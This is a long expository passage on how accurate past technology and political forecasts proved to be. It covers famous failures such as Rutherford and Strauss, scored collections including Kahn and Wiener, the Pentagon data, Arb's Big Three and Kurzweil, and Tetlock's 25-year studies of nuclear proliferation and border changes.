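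Rutherford's reasoning was sound for the methods he knew. His colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million split an atom. If each proton received one million electronvolts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. The American physicist Ernest Lawrence hoped for a better hit rate and called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship".

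A different reaction provided the solution. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, which meant that uranium atoms had split. Splitting uranium also releases neutrons that can split more uranium, so the reaction can sustain itself. The first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

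The physicist Leo Szilard recalled in *England 1933* that he was pondering Rutherford's remark as he walked through London when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction. On the blog Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein found that Szilard's 1934 patent relied on hypothetical particles and did not identify an element that would work. *Anniversary* (Adams, 2013) is therefore too generous to Szilard's early idea when it says the concept worked the first time anyone tried it. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the idea before anyone had discovered fission.

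Rutherford was less dismissive of atomic energy than his reputation suggests. Around 1930 he told a British defense official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's security, and in 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if somebody could produce them with little energy. In the view of the historian John Jenkin, summarized by Backreaction (2011), Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and talked down atomic energy to delay it. Badash and colleagues suggest he was simply irritated by wild speculation. Whatever his motive, his qualified statement was true in 1933, but anyone who took it to mean that atomic energy would never be practical was wrong.

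The Russian physicist Lev Landau gave a better forecast in 1934. He said that charged particles looked hopeless, but that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons could start and that released more of them, "one is all set". He described what the discovery would have to do without knowing whether anyone would make it.

### Expected far too soon

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In that passage he cited how much scientists had achieved in the 15 years since the discovery of fission, but he gave no cost estimate.

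Defenders of nuclear power often say that by "too cheap to meter" Strauss meant fusion, which he could not discuss because the research was secret. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. Strauss's speech dealt with fission. A few days later, when reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he said that the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion program in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

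In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". The head of a Cleveland electricity company called the slogan "a myth", because fuel accounted for only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel makes up a fifth of the bill, even free fuel leaves the customer paying the other four fifths for power stations, wires and repairs. Anyone could have done this sum at the time. A former commissioner later said that nobody had taken Strauss very seriously, so his remark is poor evidence of what experts believed. The Atlantic Council (2018) argues that much of what he predicted about famine, travel and health in the same speech has come true, but those predictions are not famous.

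Some early forecasts of fusion power were too optimistic. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. A list of overambitious goals that Gelman (2018) discusses on his statistics blog suggests one source of such confidence. Engineers had needed only about a decade to get from the atomic bomb to a reactor that could power a submarine. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, so the same interval would have produced fusion power in the early 1960s.

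That base rate came from a single case, fission, and fusion is a different problem. A fission reactor can run at ordinary temperatures, while a fusion reactor has to confine a gas at more than 100 million degrees or crush a pellet of fuel in an instant. In December 2022, 47 years after Bhabha's deadline, an American laboratory became the first to get more energy from a fusion pellet than its lasers had delivered to it. The lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released.

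Forecasters also expected travel speeds to keep rising rapidly. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, recalls 1960s visions of giant supersonic jets and trips between planets. The US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that airlines would want 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but only 14 Concordes ever entered service. Concorde was fast enough, but it burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet, and its sonic boom made it unwelcome over land. Kay notes that a transatlantic flight took about six hours in 1969 and that the service was much the same in 1999, apart from more comfortable seats. In 1968 Pan Am, then a leading American airline, began taking names for flights to the Moon, which it expected to start around 2000. More than 90,000 people signed up before the airline went out of business in 1991.

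Some of these failures may share a cause. Wang (2015) suggests that many failed predictions might have come true if energy had become extremely cheap, as many people in the 1950s expected. A list of 20 failures from that period may therefore contain far fewer than 20 independent mistakes.

### The 1937 report

*Technological Trends and National Policy* was a much more careful effort. It covered inventions that might affect American life in the following 10 to 25 years. Time's *Whither Technology?* describes it as a 450,000-word document that President Roosevelt took on a weekend cruise. William Ogburn, who had compiled the list of multiple inventions with Dorothy Thomas, directed the work. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) calls the report the first exercise in technological forecasting.

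*A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper summary, lists 13 inventions that the report urged planners to study at once, including television, plastics, synthetic rubber, air conditioning, facsimile transmission and a mechanical cotton picker. Several became very important, and the report anticipated some of their effects. It said television might put theaters into millions of homes, and asked whether the cotton picker would send surplus Southern workers to Northern and Western cities. About five million Black Southerners did move north and west between 1940 and 1970, although wartime jobs drew many of them before the machines were common.

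Other entries were less accurate. Gasoline from coal and "tray agriculture", growing crops in trays of nutrients, never became important in American life. Some statements were so vague that they could hardly be wrong, such as the one that air conditioning "may or may not" affect Southern cities within a generation.

The 13 did not include several inventions that mattered enormously within the next decade:

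| Invention | Position when the report came out | First major use |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Engineers had detected aircraft with it, mostly in secret | Air defense, 1940 |
| Jet engine | Frank Whittle had run one on a test bench | First jet aircraft, 1939 |
| Penicillin | Alexander Fleming had described it in 1929 | Mass production, 1944 |
| Electronic computer | Alan Turing had described a general-purpose machine on paper | Codebreaking, 1944 |
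| Nuclear fission | Nobody had discovered it | First reactor, 1942 |

Only fission depended on a scientific discovery that nobody had yet made, so Popper's argument accounts for just one of the five omissions. The other four were hard to spot for more ordinary reasons, such as military secrecy or lack of money.

Ogburn's theory of invention may also have misled him. His committee found that 19 important inventions took about 50 years on average to go from a first working model or patent to important use. He thought such delays gave governments enough time to study an invention and plan for it, so it made sense to focus on existing devices. But the Second World War shortened the delays. Fission went from a laboratory finding to a working bomb in less than seven years.

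### Edison's phonograph

An inventor can also misjudge what people will do with a device that already works. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877 and predicted the next year, in the *North American Review*, that people would use it mainly for dictating letters. He also listed talking books, toys, recordings of family voices, and music, which became its main use.

Companies tried to rent phonographs to offices, but the machines were unreliable and stenographers disliked them. In 1889 a businessman in San Francisco put coin-operated phonographs in a saloon, and customers paid to hear music. Entertainment soon became the main business. Edison had foreseen this use but underestimated the demand for it.

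His mistake seems to have been common. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technological changes themselves.

### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed two explanations for mistakenly pessimistic forecasts. In a "failure of nerve", the forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they support. In a "failure of imagination", the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

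Clarke used Newcomb as an example of the first failure and Rutherford as an example of the second. Newcomb fits well, since everything the Wrights needed was available in 1903. Rutherford fits less well, because he limited his claim to what was known at the time and later named slow neutrons as a possible way forward.

The two failures have different remedies. A skeptic in Newcomb's position could have checked his calculation against a working glider. Fission had not been discovered in 1933, so a forecaster then could at best have assigned some probability to discoveries she couldn't describe.

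Strauss, Bhabha and Pan Am expected too much, which neither failure explains. Clarke made the same mistake in his own timetable, which had people colonizing other planets by about 2000. He needed a better idea of what this would cost and who would pay for it, and more nerve and imagination would not have helped.

### Which failures branching explains

The branching argument, that forecasts fail because they depend on a long chain of uncertain steps, can't explain the failures of 1903. When the Times and Newcomb published their articles, the Wrights were already at Kitty Hawk preparing to fly. Strauss overlooked a fact about electricity bills that a utility executive could point out at the time, and the supersonic forecasters misjudged costs and noise. Rutherford's forecast failed because one key discovery had not yet been made.

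Branching is more useful for explaining why the 1937 committee could not have predicted when the atomic bomb would be built. The timing depended on a discovery in Berlin, the scientists who fled Europe, and the American decision to pay for an enormous wartime project. The Moon flights also depended on a long series of political and commercial decisions. The broader claim that aircraft would become much faster between 1937 and 1962 did not depend on any of these events.

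The argument even counts against pessimism like Newcomb's. His claim could be true only if every design using known materials failed, so the Wrights needed just one working design to disprove it. The more possible designs there were, the more cautious he should have been.

### What a list of failures can show

These cases show that confident experts can be proved badly wrong, sometimes within weeks, and they illustrate several ways this happens. They don't show how often it happens, because people collect memorable failures like these and forget forecasts that were correct but dull.

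Suppose experts made 10,000 forecasts about technology, and an editor wants 100 spectacular failures for a book. She has 500 failures to choose from if the experts were wrong 5% of the time, and 8,000 if they were wrong 80% of the time. She can fill the book in either case, so readers can't tell from the book how often the experts were wrong.

Newcomb's essays also contain correct forecasts, which an editor collecting failures would leave out. He ridiculed a plan to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, for which Congress had sent an expedition to Texas. He also rejected a proposal for a balloon with a vacuum inside, because no known material was both light enough and strong enough for the shell. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong would have failed in both cases.

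Lists of failed forecasts also include items that don't belong. Many quote Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office, as saying in 1899 that everything that could be invented had been invented. The librarian Samuel Sass looked into the story in the 1980s and found no evidence that Duell said it. The list of goals that Gelman discusses includes, as a miss, an American program begun in 1964 to put an artificial heart into a person by the end of the decade. But a surgeon in Houston implanted one in April 1969, and it kept the patient alive for almost three days until a transplant. Whether the program met its goal depends on whether a temporary heart counts.

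Striking successes are no better a sample than striking failures. Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, presents a 1950s magazine prediction of a personal helicopter with ramjets, which failed, and a 1937 prediction of cooking with high-frequency radio waves, which came true. He could as easily have chosen two failures or two successes. H. G. Wells appears in many collections of successful prophecies because he wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel that the physicist Leo Szilard read. But in 1901, Wells had written that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking.

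## Collections of old technology forecasts, scored

Scoring a whole set of old forecasts is a fairer test than collecting famous cases. People who have done this report success rates from 3% to more than 70%. Some forecasters were probably better than others, but the scoring rules and the difficulty of the forecasts also varied a great deal.

### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had a panel of eight experts rate the list.

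Each expert marked each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 "just wrong", and a 5 a forecast that made the expert wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that threshold. The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

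Under this rule, a forecast can fail even when most experts think the innovation has arrived. If six experts think it has arrived and give it a 2, while two think it hasn't and give it a 3, the average is 2.25 and the forecast fails. If two of the six are impressed enough to give it a 1 instead, the average drops to 2 and the forecast passes, so the result depends partly on how much the experts admired the forecast.

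The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication to be correct, but no more than 50% in any other field. Albright asks whether Moore's law had made computing more predictable. Another possible explanation is that Kahn and Wiener were equally optimistic about every field. They forecast that all 100 developments would happen, so optimists would score best in whichever field advanced fastest. Kay takes this view, arguing that anyone who projected past progress forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics.

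Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, worked out roughly how confident Kahn and Wiener were in their forecasts, which did not include a probability for each innovation. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each of the first hundred innovations, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. They described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought the first hundred were each more than 83% likely.

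If Kahn and Wiener gave each of their hundred forecasts a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45. Giving each a 50% chance would have earned them a better score, 0.25. They wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict "any particular aspect" of the future. Muehlhauser thinks they meant this to apply to the book's broad scenarios, not its list of innovations, and he concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

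It is harder to say whether they chose their hundred innovations well, because nobody asked other informed people in 1967 about the same list. A result of 45 is impressive if engineers would have expected 20 of the hundred to arrive by 2000, but poor if they would have expected 70.

### Forecasts with a date attached

The US Department of Defense wanted a much larger test so it could compare new forecasting methods with the record of old ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, carried it out in 2012. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 government, industry and university documents. They considered 2,092 specific enough to assess and were able to score 1,055 against later evidence, less than half of the total extracted.

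*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) is a journal article that Mullins and her colleagues published from this research. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A five-year forecast could be wrong by a year and a half, and a 20-year forecast by six years. By this rule, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more.

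The drop is striking because long-range forecasts could miss by more years and still count as correct. The researchers excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the result doesn't cover very long horizons. The long-range forecasts may also have covered harder subjects.

According to New Space Economy, six of the eight forecasting methods in Mullins's data did better than a "theoretical random guess". But it is hard to say whether 14% is worse than guessing, because a date has no fixed set of answers to guess from. When Tetlock asked experts whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same, there were three possible answers, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

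Under the 30% rule, a guess that an invention will arrive in 20 years succeeds if the invention arrives between years 14 and 26, a window of 12 years. The guess has a 30% chance of success if the invention is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, and a 12% chance if the period is a century. A success rate of 14% is much worse than guessing in the first case and slightly better in the second, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Muehlhauser found the random-guess models in this research unconvincing.

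In the article's comparison of methods, forecasters who used quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate overall and better at predicting when something would happen. Experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. However, subjects with records good enough to extend a trend may be easier to forecast by any method. In this collection too, forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why.

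### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much more encouraging result over a longer horizon. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they searched publications from the 1990s for descriptions of warfare in 2020 and chose five, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. They took 81 forecasts from these sources, including one that an army would use a robotic ground vehicle as a scout.

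Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts in their own fields, and each forecast had at least four judges. They could give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Most gave half credit to the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, presumably because the best-known aircraft of this kind mainly carries troops. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave more weight to the judges who knew the subject best.

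"Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon" describes the forecasts' overall accuracy as "quite high", though accuracy differed greatly between information technologies and technologies meant to have physical effects. It concludes that such forecasts are good enough to guide long-term research spending.

Kott and Perconti generously counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in any advanced country had a working system that had passed its tests, was selling one, or was using one experimentally. No army had to adopt it, because they reasoned that adoption depends on whether there is a war, which is a separate thing to forecast. They were harsh on conditional forecasts. When an author had written that something was possible if research went well, they rewrote it as a plain statement that it would exist.

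The two research teams could score the same forecast in opposite ways. Suppose somebody in 2026 predicts solar paint by 2050. The 30% rule used by Fye and colleagues allows an error of about seven years, so they would count a success only if the paint arrived between 2043 and 2057. If a firm successfully tests it in 2038 and starts selling it in 2040, Kott and Perconti would count a success, but Fye and colleagues would count a failure because the paint came too early. If it arrives in 2055, Kott and Perconti would count a failure, and Fye and colleagues would count a success.

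Kott and Perconti also describe a study of mental health care forecasts that has a clearer standard of comparison. In 1981, researchers listed 18 possible developments and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Random guessing with a coin would do at least that well only about 5% of the time. This is some evidence of skill over 30 years, but 18 predictions about one profession are very few, and a coin is easy to beat if some of the developments were plainly unlikely.

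### Three novelists

The most public dispute about such records concerns individual futurists. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. When skeptics asked how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future, he commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

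Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for predictions. It marked each prediction as correct, incorrect, or ambiguous/near miss. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) gives the totals for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages exclude the ambiguous cases. The last column below shows the percentages with those cases counted as wrong.

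| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate if ambiguous cases are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's forecasts impressed Karnofsky. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, though he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Heinlein's forecasts looked much worse. He predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

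Karnofsky judged the record "fine", meaning mediocre but far from hopeless. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) gives Arb's own view that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky had a stake in the answer, since he wanted people to take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. He acknowledged that there was no clear benchmark and that others might read the results differently.

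### Luu's lower scores

In September 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu published his own scores for predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu couldn't give most of the others a meaningful score, because their predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future.

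The two assessments differ partly because they treated doubtful cases differently. Luu judged predictions as written, so he counted near misses as wrong. He also refused to score predictions that could not turn out false. One prediction that Arb had marked as right was that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would have excluded it, because a claim that something "may well" happen isn't false if it doesn't happen.

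But this can't be the main reason for the gap. Even if every ambiguous case counts as wrong, the novelists score 28 to 40%, several times the scores of Luu's futurists. Excluding vague successes like the one about creativity would lower the novelists' scores further, but Luu accepts that they would probably stay ahead.

The choice of people probably matters more. Neither Karnofsky nor Luu picked people for their accuracy, but they drew on very different groups. Publishers and television producers are more likely to make someone famous for predicting a revolution than for predicting small improvements, so a list of famous futurists is likely to include many people who make extreme claims. Luu found that most of his futurists relied on one or two big ideas, usually exponential growth, and knew little about the technologies they discussed.

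For contrast, Luu added some people who were not professional futurists. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions right, though most looked only five to ten years ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against people who made rash claims. Luu chose these people from memory because he thought they had done well, and he warns that this could bias the comparison.

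A forecaster's score also depends heavily on how difficult the predictions are. Caplan could keep his perfect record for years without ever warning anyone of a major change. Arb tried to allow for difficulty by grading each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). On predictions graded 4 or 5, Asimov was right in 10 of 21 clear cases and Heinlein in 1 of 17. This result makes Asimov's record more impressive, because a forecaster who was only good at stating the obvious would do much worse on the hard predictions.

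The people who graded the difficulty already knew how things had turned out, and it is hard to remember how strange a mobile phone would have seemed in 1964. They also didn't always agree. Clarke predicted that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing the friends' location. Arb first graded this as difficult and later lowered the difficulty grade to a 3, which Karnofsky thought was wrong.

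Missing dates cause similar trouble. Most of the novelists' predictions had no deadline, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. That deadline, which the author never chose, could then determine whether a forecast counted as failed or as not yet fulfilled.

### Kurzweil's record, counted five ways

Kurzweil is the best subject for comparing scoring methods because several people have assessed his predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009 and 2019, many of them about computers. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them on a scale from "true" to "false". He gave each volunteer the statements in a different random order so that they would not all judge only the early ones. A second group of volunteers worked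 separately. Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, and Slashdot published the percentages.

| Who scored | What they scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | Predictions for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Second group of volunteers | Predictions for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true |
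| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | Predictions for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list | 7% correct |

Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. The volunteers were more critical of his 2019 predictions than of his 2009 ones, which fits the usual decline in accuracy over longer horizons. But Kurzweil expects progress to accelerate, so he predicted much more dramatic changes for 2019, which would have been harder to get right at any horizon.

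Several of these percentages depend on how the scorers counted. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one of the two right by predicting no change to local roads.

Luu also objects to how people have used the 2019 results. The volunteers marked predictions as fully true in 12% of their judgments, but this doesn't mean that 12% of the predictions were true, as Karnofsky took it to. If 12% of the volunteers called each prediction true and the rest called it false, 12% of the judgments would be "true" even though most volunteers rejected every prediction. When Luu averaged the judgments for each prediction and rounded to the nearest mark, only 3 of the 105 came out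 as true and 32 as false.

Luu's method is also strict, because a prediction needs near-unanimous support to count as true. If 17 of 20 volunteers call a prediction true (a mark of 1) and three call it false (a mark of 5), the average is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true". Counting as false requires near-unanimity too, so it is still bad for Kurzweil that ten times as many predictions were rated false as true.

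A forecast that comes true late can count as a failure or as a valuable warning. Kurzweil predicted that telephones would translate between languages by the early 2000s. Luu marked this wrong because the technology still worked very poorly in 2010, but phones can now translate a conversation fairly well. A company that planned its products around Kurzweil's date would have lost money, but the forecast might have helped a student choose a career.

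Some of Kurzweil's misses are not merely late. In 2001, he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016, he expected this to happen by 2029. In those 15 years, his deadline had moved 18 years later. His correct predictions don't make the bold ones more credible, because Luu found that they tended to be safe and unexciting, such as that the economy would not collapse.

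### One forecast, two fair judges

Careful scorers can disagree even when they use the same rule and know all the facts. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a "central data storage facility with wide access" for retrieving information would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Two judges who both want to be fair to the author could score this forecast differently.

The first judge marks the forecast as correct and thinks it rather good, because she judges it by the standards of 1964. A computer then filled a room, and few people outside universities, large companies and governments had ever used one, so she counts a service that thousands of people could search from their own offices as wide access. Lawyers in the United States could search Lexis, a central database of court decisions, from 1973. In the 1980s, millions of French households could use the Minitel network to look up telephone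 numbers and train times.

The second judge takes "wide access" to mean that ordinary people in most rich countries could use the facility. That happened only with the World Wide Web in the late 1990s, several years later than forecast. He also points out that the web has no central facility. Its information is spread over millions of computers, while the author seems to have imagined something like a giant library. He marks the forecast as wrong.

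The two judges disagree about what the author meant, so neither has made a mistake, and more research into the 1970s would not settle the matter. Such disagreements can change a collection's score considerably when many forecasts are ambiguous. Suppose a collection of 100 contains 30 that are clearly right, 40 that are clearly wrong and 30 like this one. A lenient judge would score it 60%, a strict judge 30%, and a judge who leaves out the doubtful cases 43%. All three scores are defensible, so the same collection could be used to argue that futurists forecast well or badly.

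### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

After looking for the best evidence of this kind, including the studies by Albright, Fye and Kott, Muehlhauser concluded in 2019 that it is difficult to learn much of value from old long-range forecasts. He even commissioned the researchers behind the Pentagon's collection to do a new study of long-range forecasts, and found its results hard to learn from too. He gives seven reasons:

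1. Many forecasts are too vague to judge.
2. The facts needed to check a precise forecast may not exist. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the researchers found two sources that disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.
3. Forecasters seldom stated probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.
4. There is usually no baseline to show how hard the forecasts were.
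5. Forecasters had little reason to try to be accurate. Even in the most prominent exercises, Muehlhauser found no sign that the organizers or their funders ever checked the results.
6. Hardly any study can show why some forecasts did better than others, because nobody assigned forecasters to different methods at random.
7. Old forecasts may be unlike the ones people want to make today, in both subject and method.

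Scorers can set aside vague forecasts and those they cannot check, as Mullins did, although the remaining forecasts may not be typical. Because the forecasters had weak incentives, the old records may understate what a careful forecaster could achieve. Karnofsky makes a similar point about his novelists, who mostly seem to have been guessing without much research. Luu replies that effort helps only if it leads to an understanding of the subject, and that adding probabilities to a poor analysis doesn't improve it.

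The lack of a baseline is the most serious problem, because scorers can't fix it afterwards. They can use an archive to work out that 45% of a list came true, but not whether its author knew more than his contemporaries. Later judges can guess how surprising each forecast would have seemed at the time, as Arb's did, but they already know what happened.

### Failure, success or ignorance

We can learn little from these archives about how much skill long-range forecasters have, but they are more useful on some narrower points.

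The collections show that some prominent forecasters were badly overconfident. Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected more than 80 of their hundred innovations to happen, and about 45 did. Kurzweil rated 86% of his own predictions correct, while every independent count in the table put him below half. The choice of scoring rule can't easily explain gaps this large. Karnofsky accepts that past futurists were overconfident but thinks they could still make interesting predictions that had a reasonable chance of coming true.

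Many of the forecasts in these collections came true, because they covered broad classes of outcomes, such as the widespread use of computers in business. Their success is evidence against the most sweeping version of the branching argument, that every claim about the world 30 years ahead deserves almost no confidence.

Accuracy also seems to fall as the horizon lengthens, though the archives can't show how quickly. The drop from 38% to 14% in the Pentagon's collection is the clearest evidence, but it depends on a rule about dates that might not suit other kinds of forecasts. Kott and Perconti found high accuracy at 20 to 30 years, but they asked a different question about different technologies.

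Kahn and Wiener could have made their list far more informative with very little effort by writing a probability beside each innovation and asking a few engineers outside their institute to do the same.

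## Forecasting studies that followed experts for up to 25 years

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts to put probabilities on their forecasts so that he could score them later. An argument about the Soviet Union gave him the idea. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that liberals feared President Reagan would provoke the Soviet leaders into a harder line, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Mikhail Gorbachev then introduced reforms that almost nobody expected, and both sides explained afterwards why events had proved them right, which would have been harder if they had written down probabilities in advance.

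### The five-year claim

Tetlock published his main results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His forecasters answered questions about some 60 countries, such as whether defense spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts were overconfident. Events they were 85% sure of happened about 65 to 70% of the time. They also did little better than educated people who followed the news. Many readers concluded that experts are useless, which Tetlock calls a misconception.

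Another popular conclusion, that experts' accuracy falls to chance within about five years, is much stronger than what Tetlock wrote. Open Philanthropy quotes a passage from *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with Dan Gardner, in which he writes that in his research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out", and a decline *toward* chance can be small. He adds that there is no evidence that anyone can predict politics or the economy ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

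When Muehlhauser looked up the scores, he found a smaller decline than he had assumed. Converted into more familiar quantities, they look like this:

| | Typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, usually 3–5 years ahead | 16 points | 13% |
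| Non-experts, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, usually 3–5 years ahead | 14 points | 13% |

Random guesses would predict none of the variation, so the experts were still well above chance at three to five years.

The book had little evidence about longer-range forecasts, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year forecasts had come due. In 2024 Tetlock and colleagues corrected the popular account that the project had shown forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile. They wrote that the project "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy".

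### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock had asked small groups of forecasters 25-year questions as a side project. Few people expected anyone to have skill at that range, so he asked these questions only when he had the chance. By 2022 all the 25-year periods had ended, and he and his colleagues scored the answers.

In 1988, 13 forecasters considered 21 possible new nuclear powers, from Pakistan and North Korea to Sweden and Brazil. In 1997, 34 forecasters considered a slightly different list of 21, along with 40 possible border changes. The forecasters estimated the chance of each event within 5, 10 and 25 years. To count as a new nuclear power, a country had to declare that it had nuclear weapons and carry out at least one verifiable test. A border change could be a secession or a transfer of land from one country to another.

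The researchers classed people as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were nuclear experts. Of the 34 in 1997, 11 were nuclear experts and nine were experts on borders. The others were highly educated generalists.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so these three countries account for five events among 42 questions. Nine of the 40 borders changed, including those of Sudan and Ukraine.

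The table gives the Brier scores. To make the base-rate forecast, a forecaster would have needed to know in advance how many events would happen in each period, though not where.

| | Share of events that happened | Always "no change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
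| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three periods, nuclear experts scored an average of 0.034 and non-experts 0.057, while the base-rate forecast scored about 0.07. For the 25-year period, the experts gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that later tested a bomb and 9% to the others. The non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

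Nuclear experts raised fewer false alarms than non-experts. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that experts would exaggerate the danger because doing so makes their work seem more important.

On questions about borders, experts did no better than non-experts. The experts averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups beat the base rate, so they had some skill.

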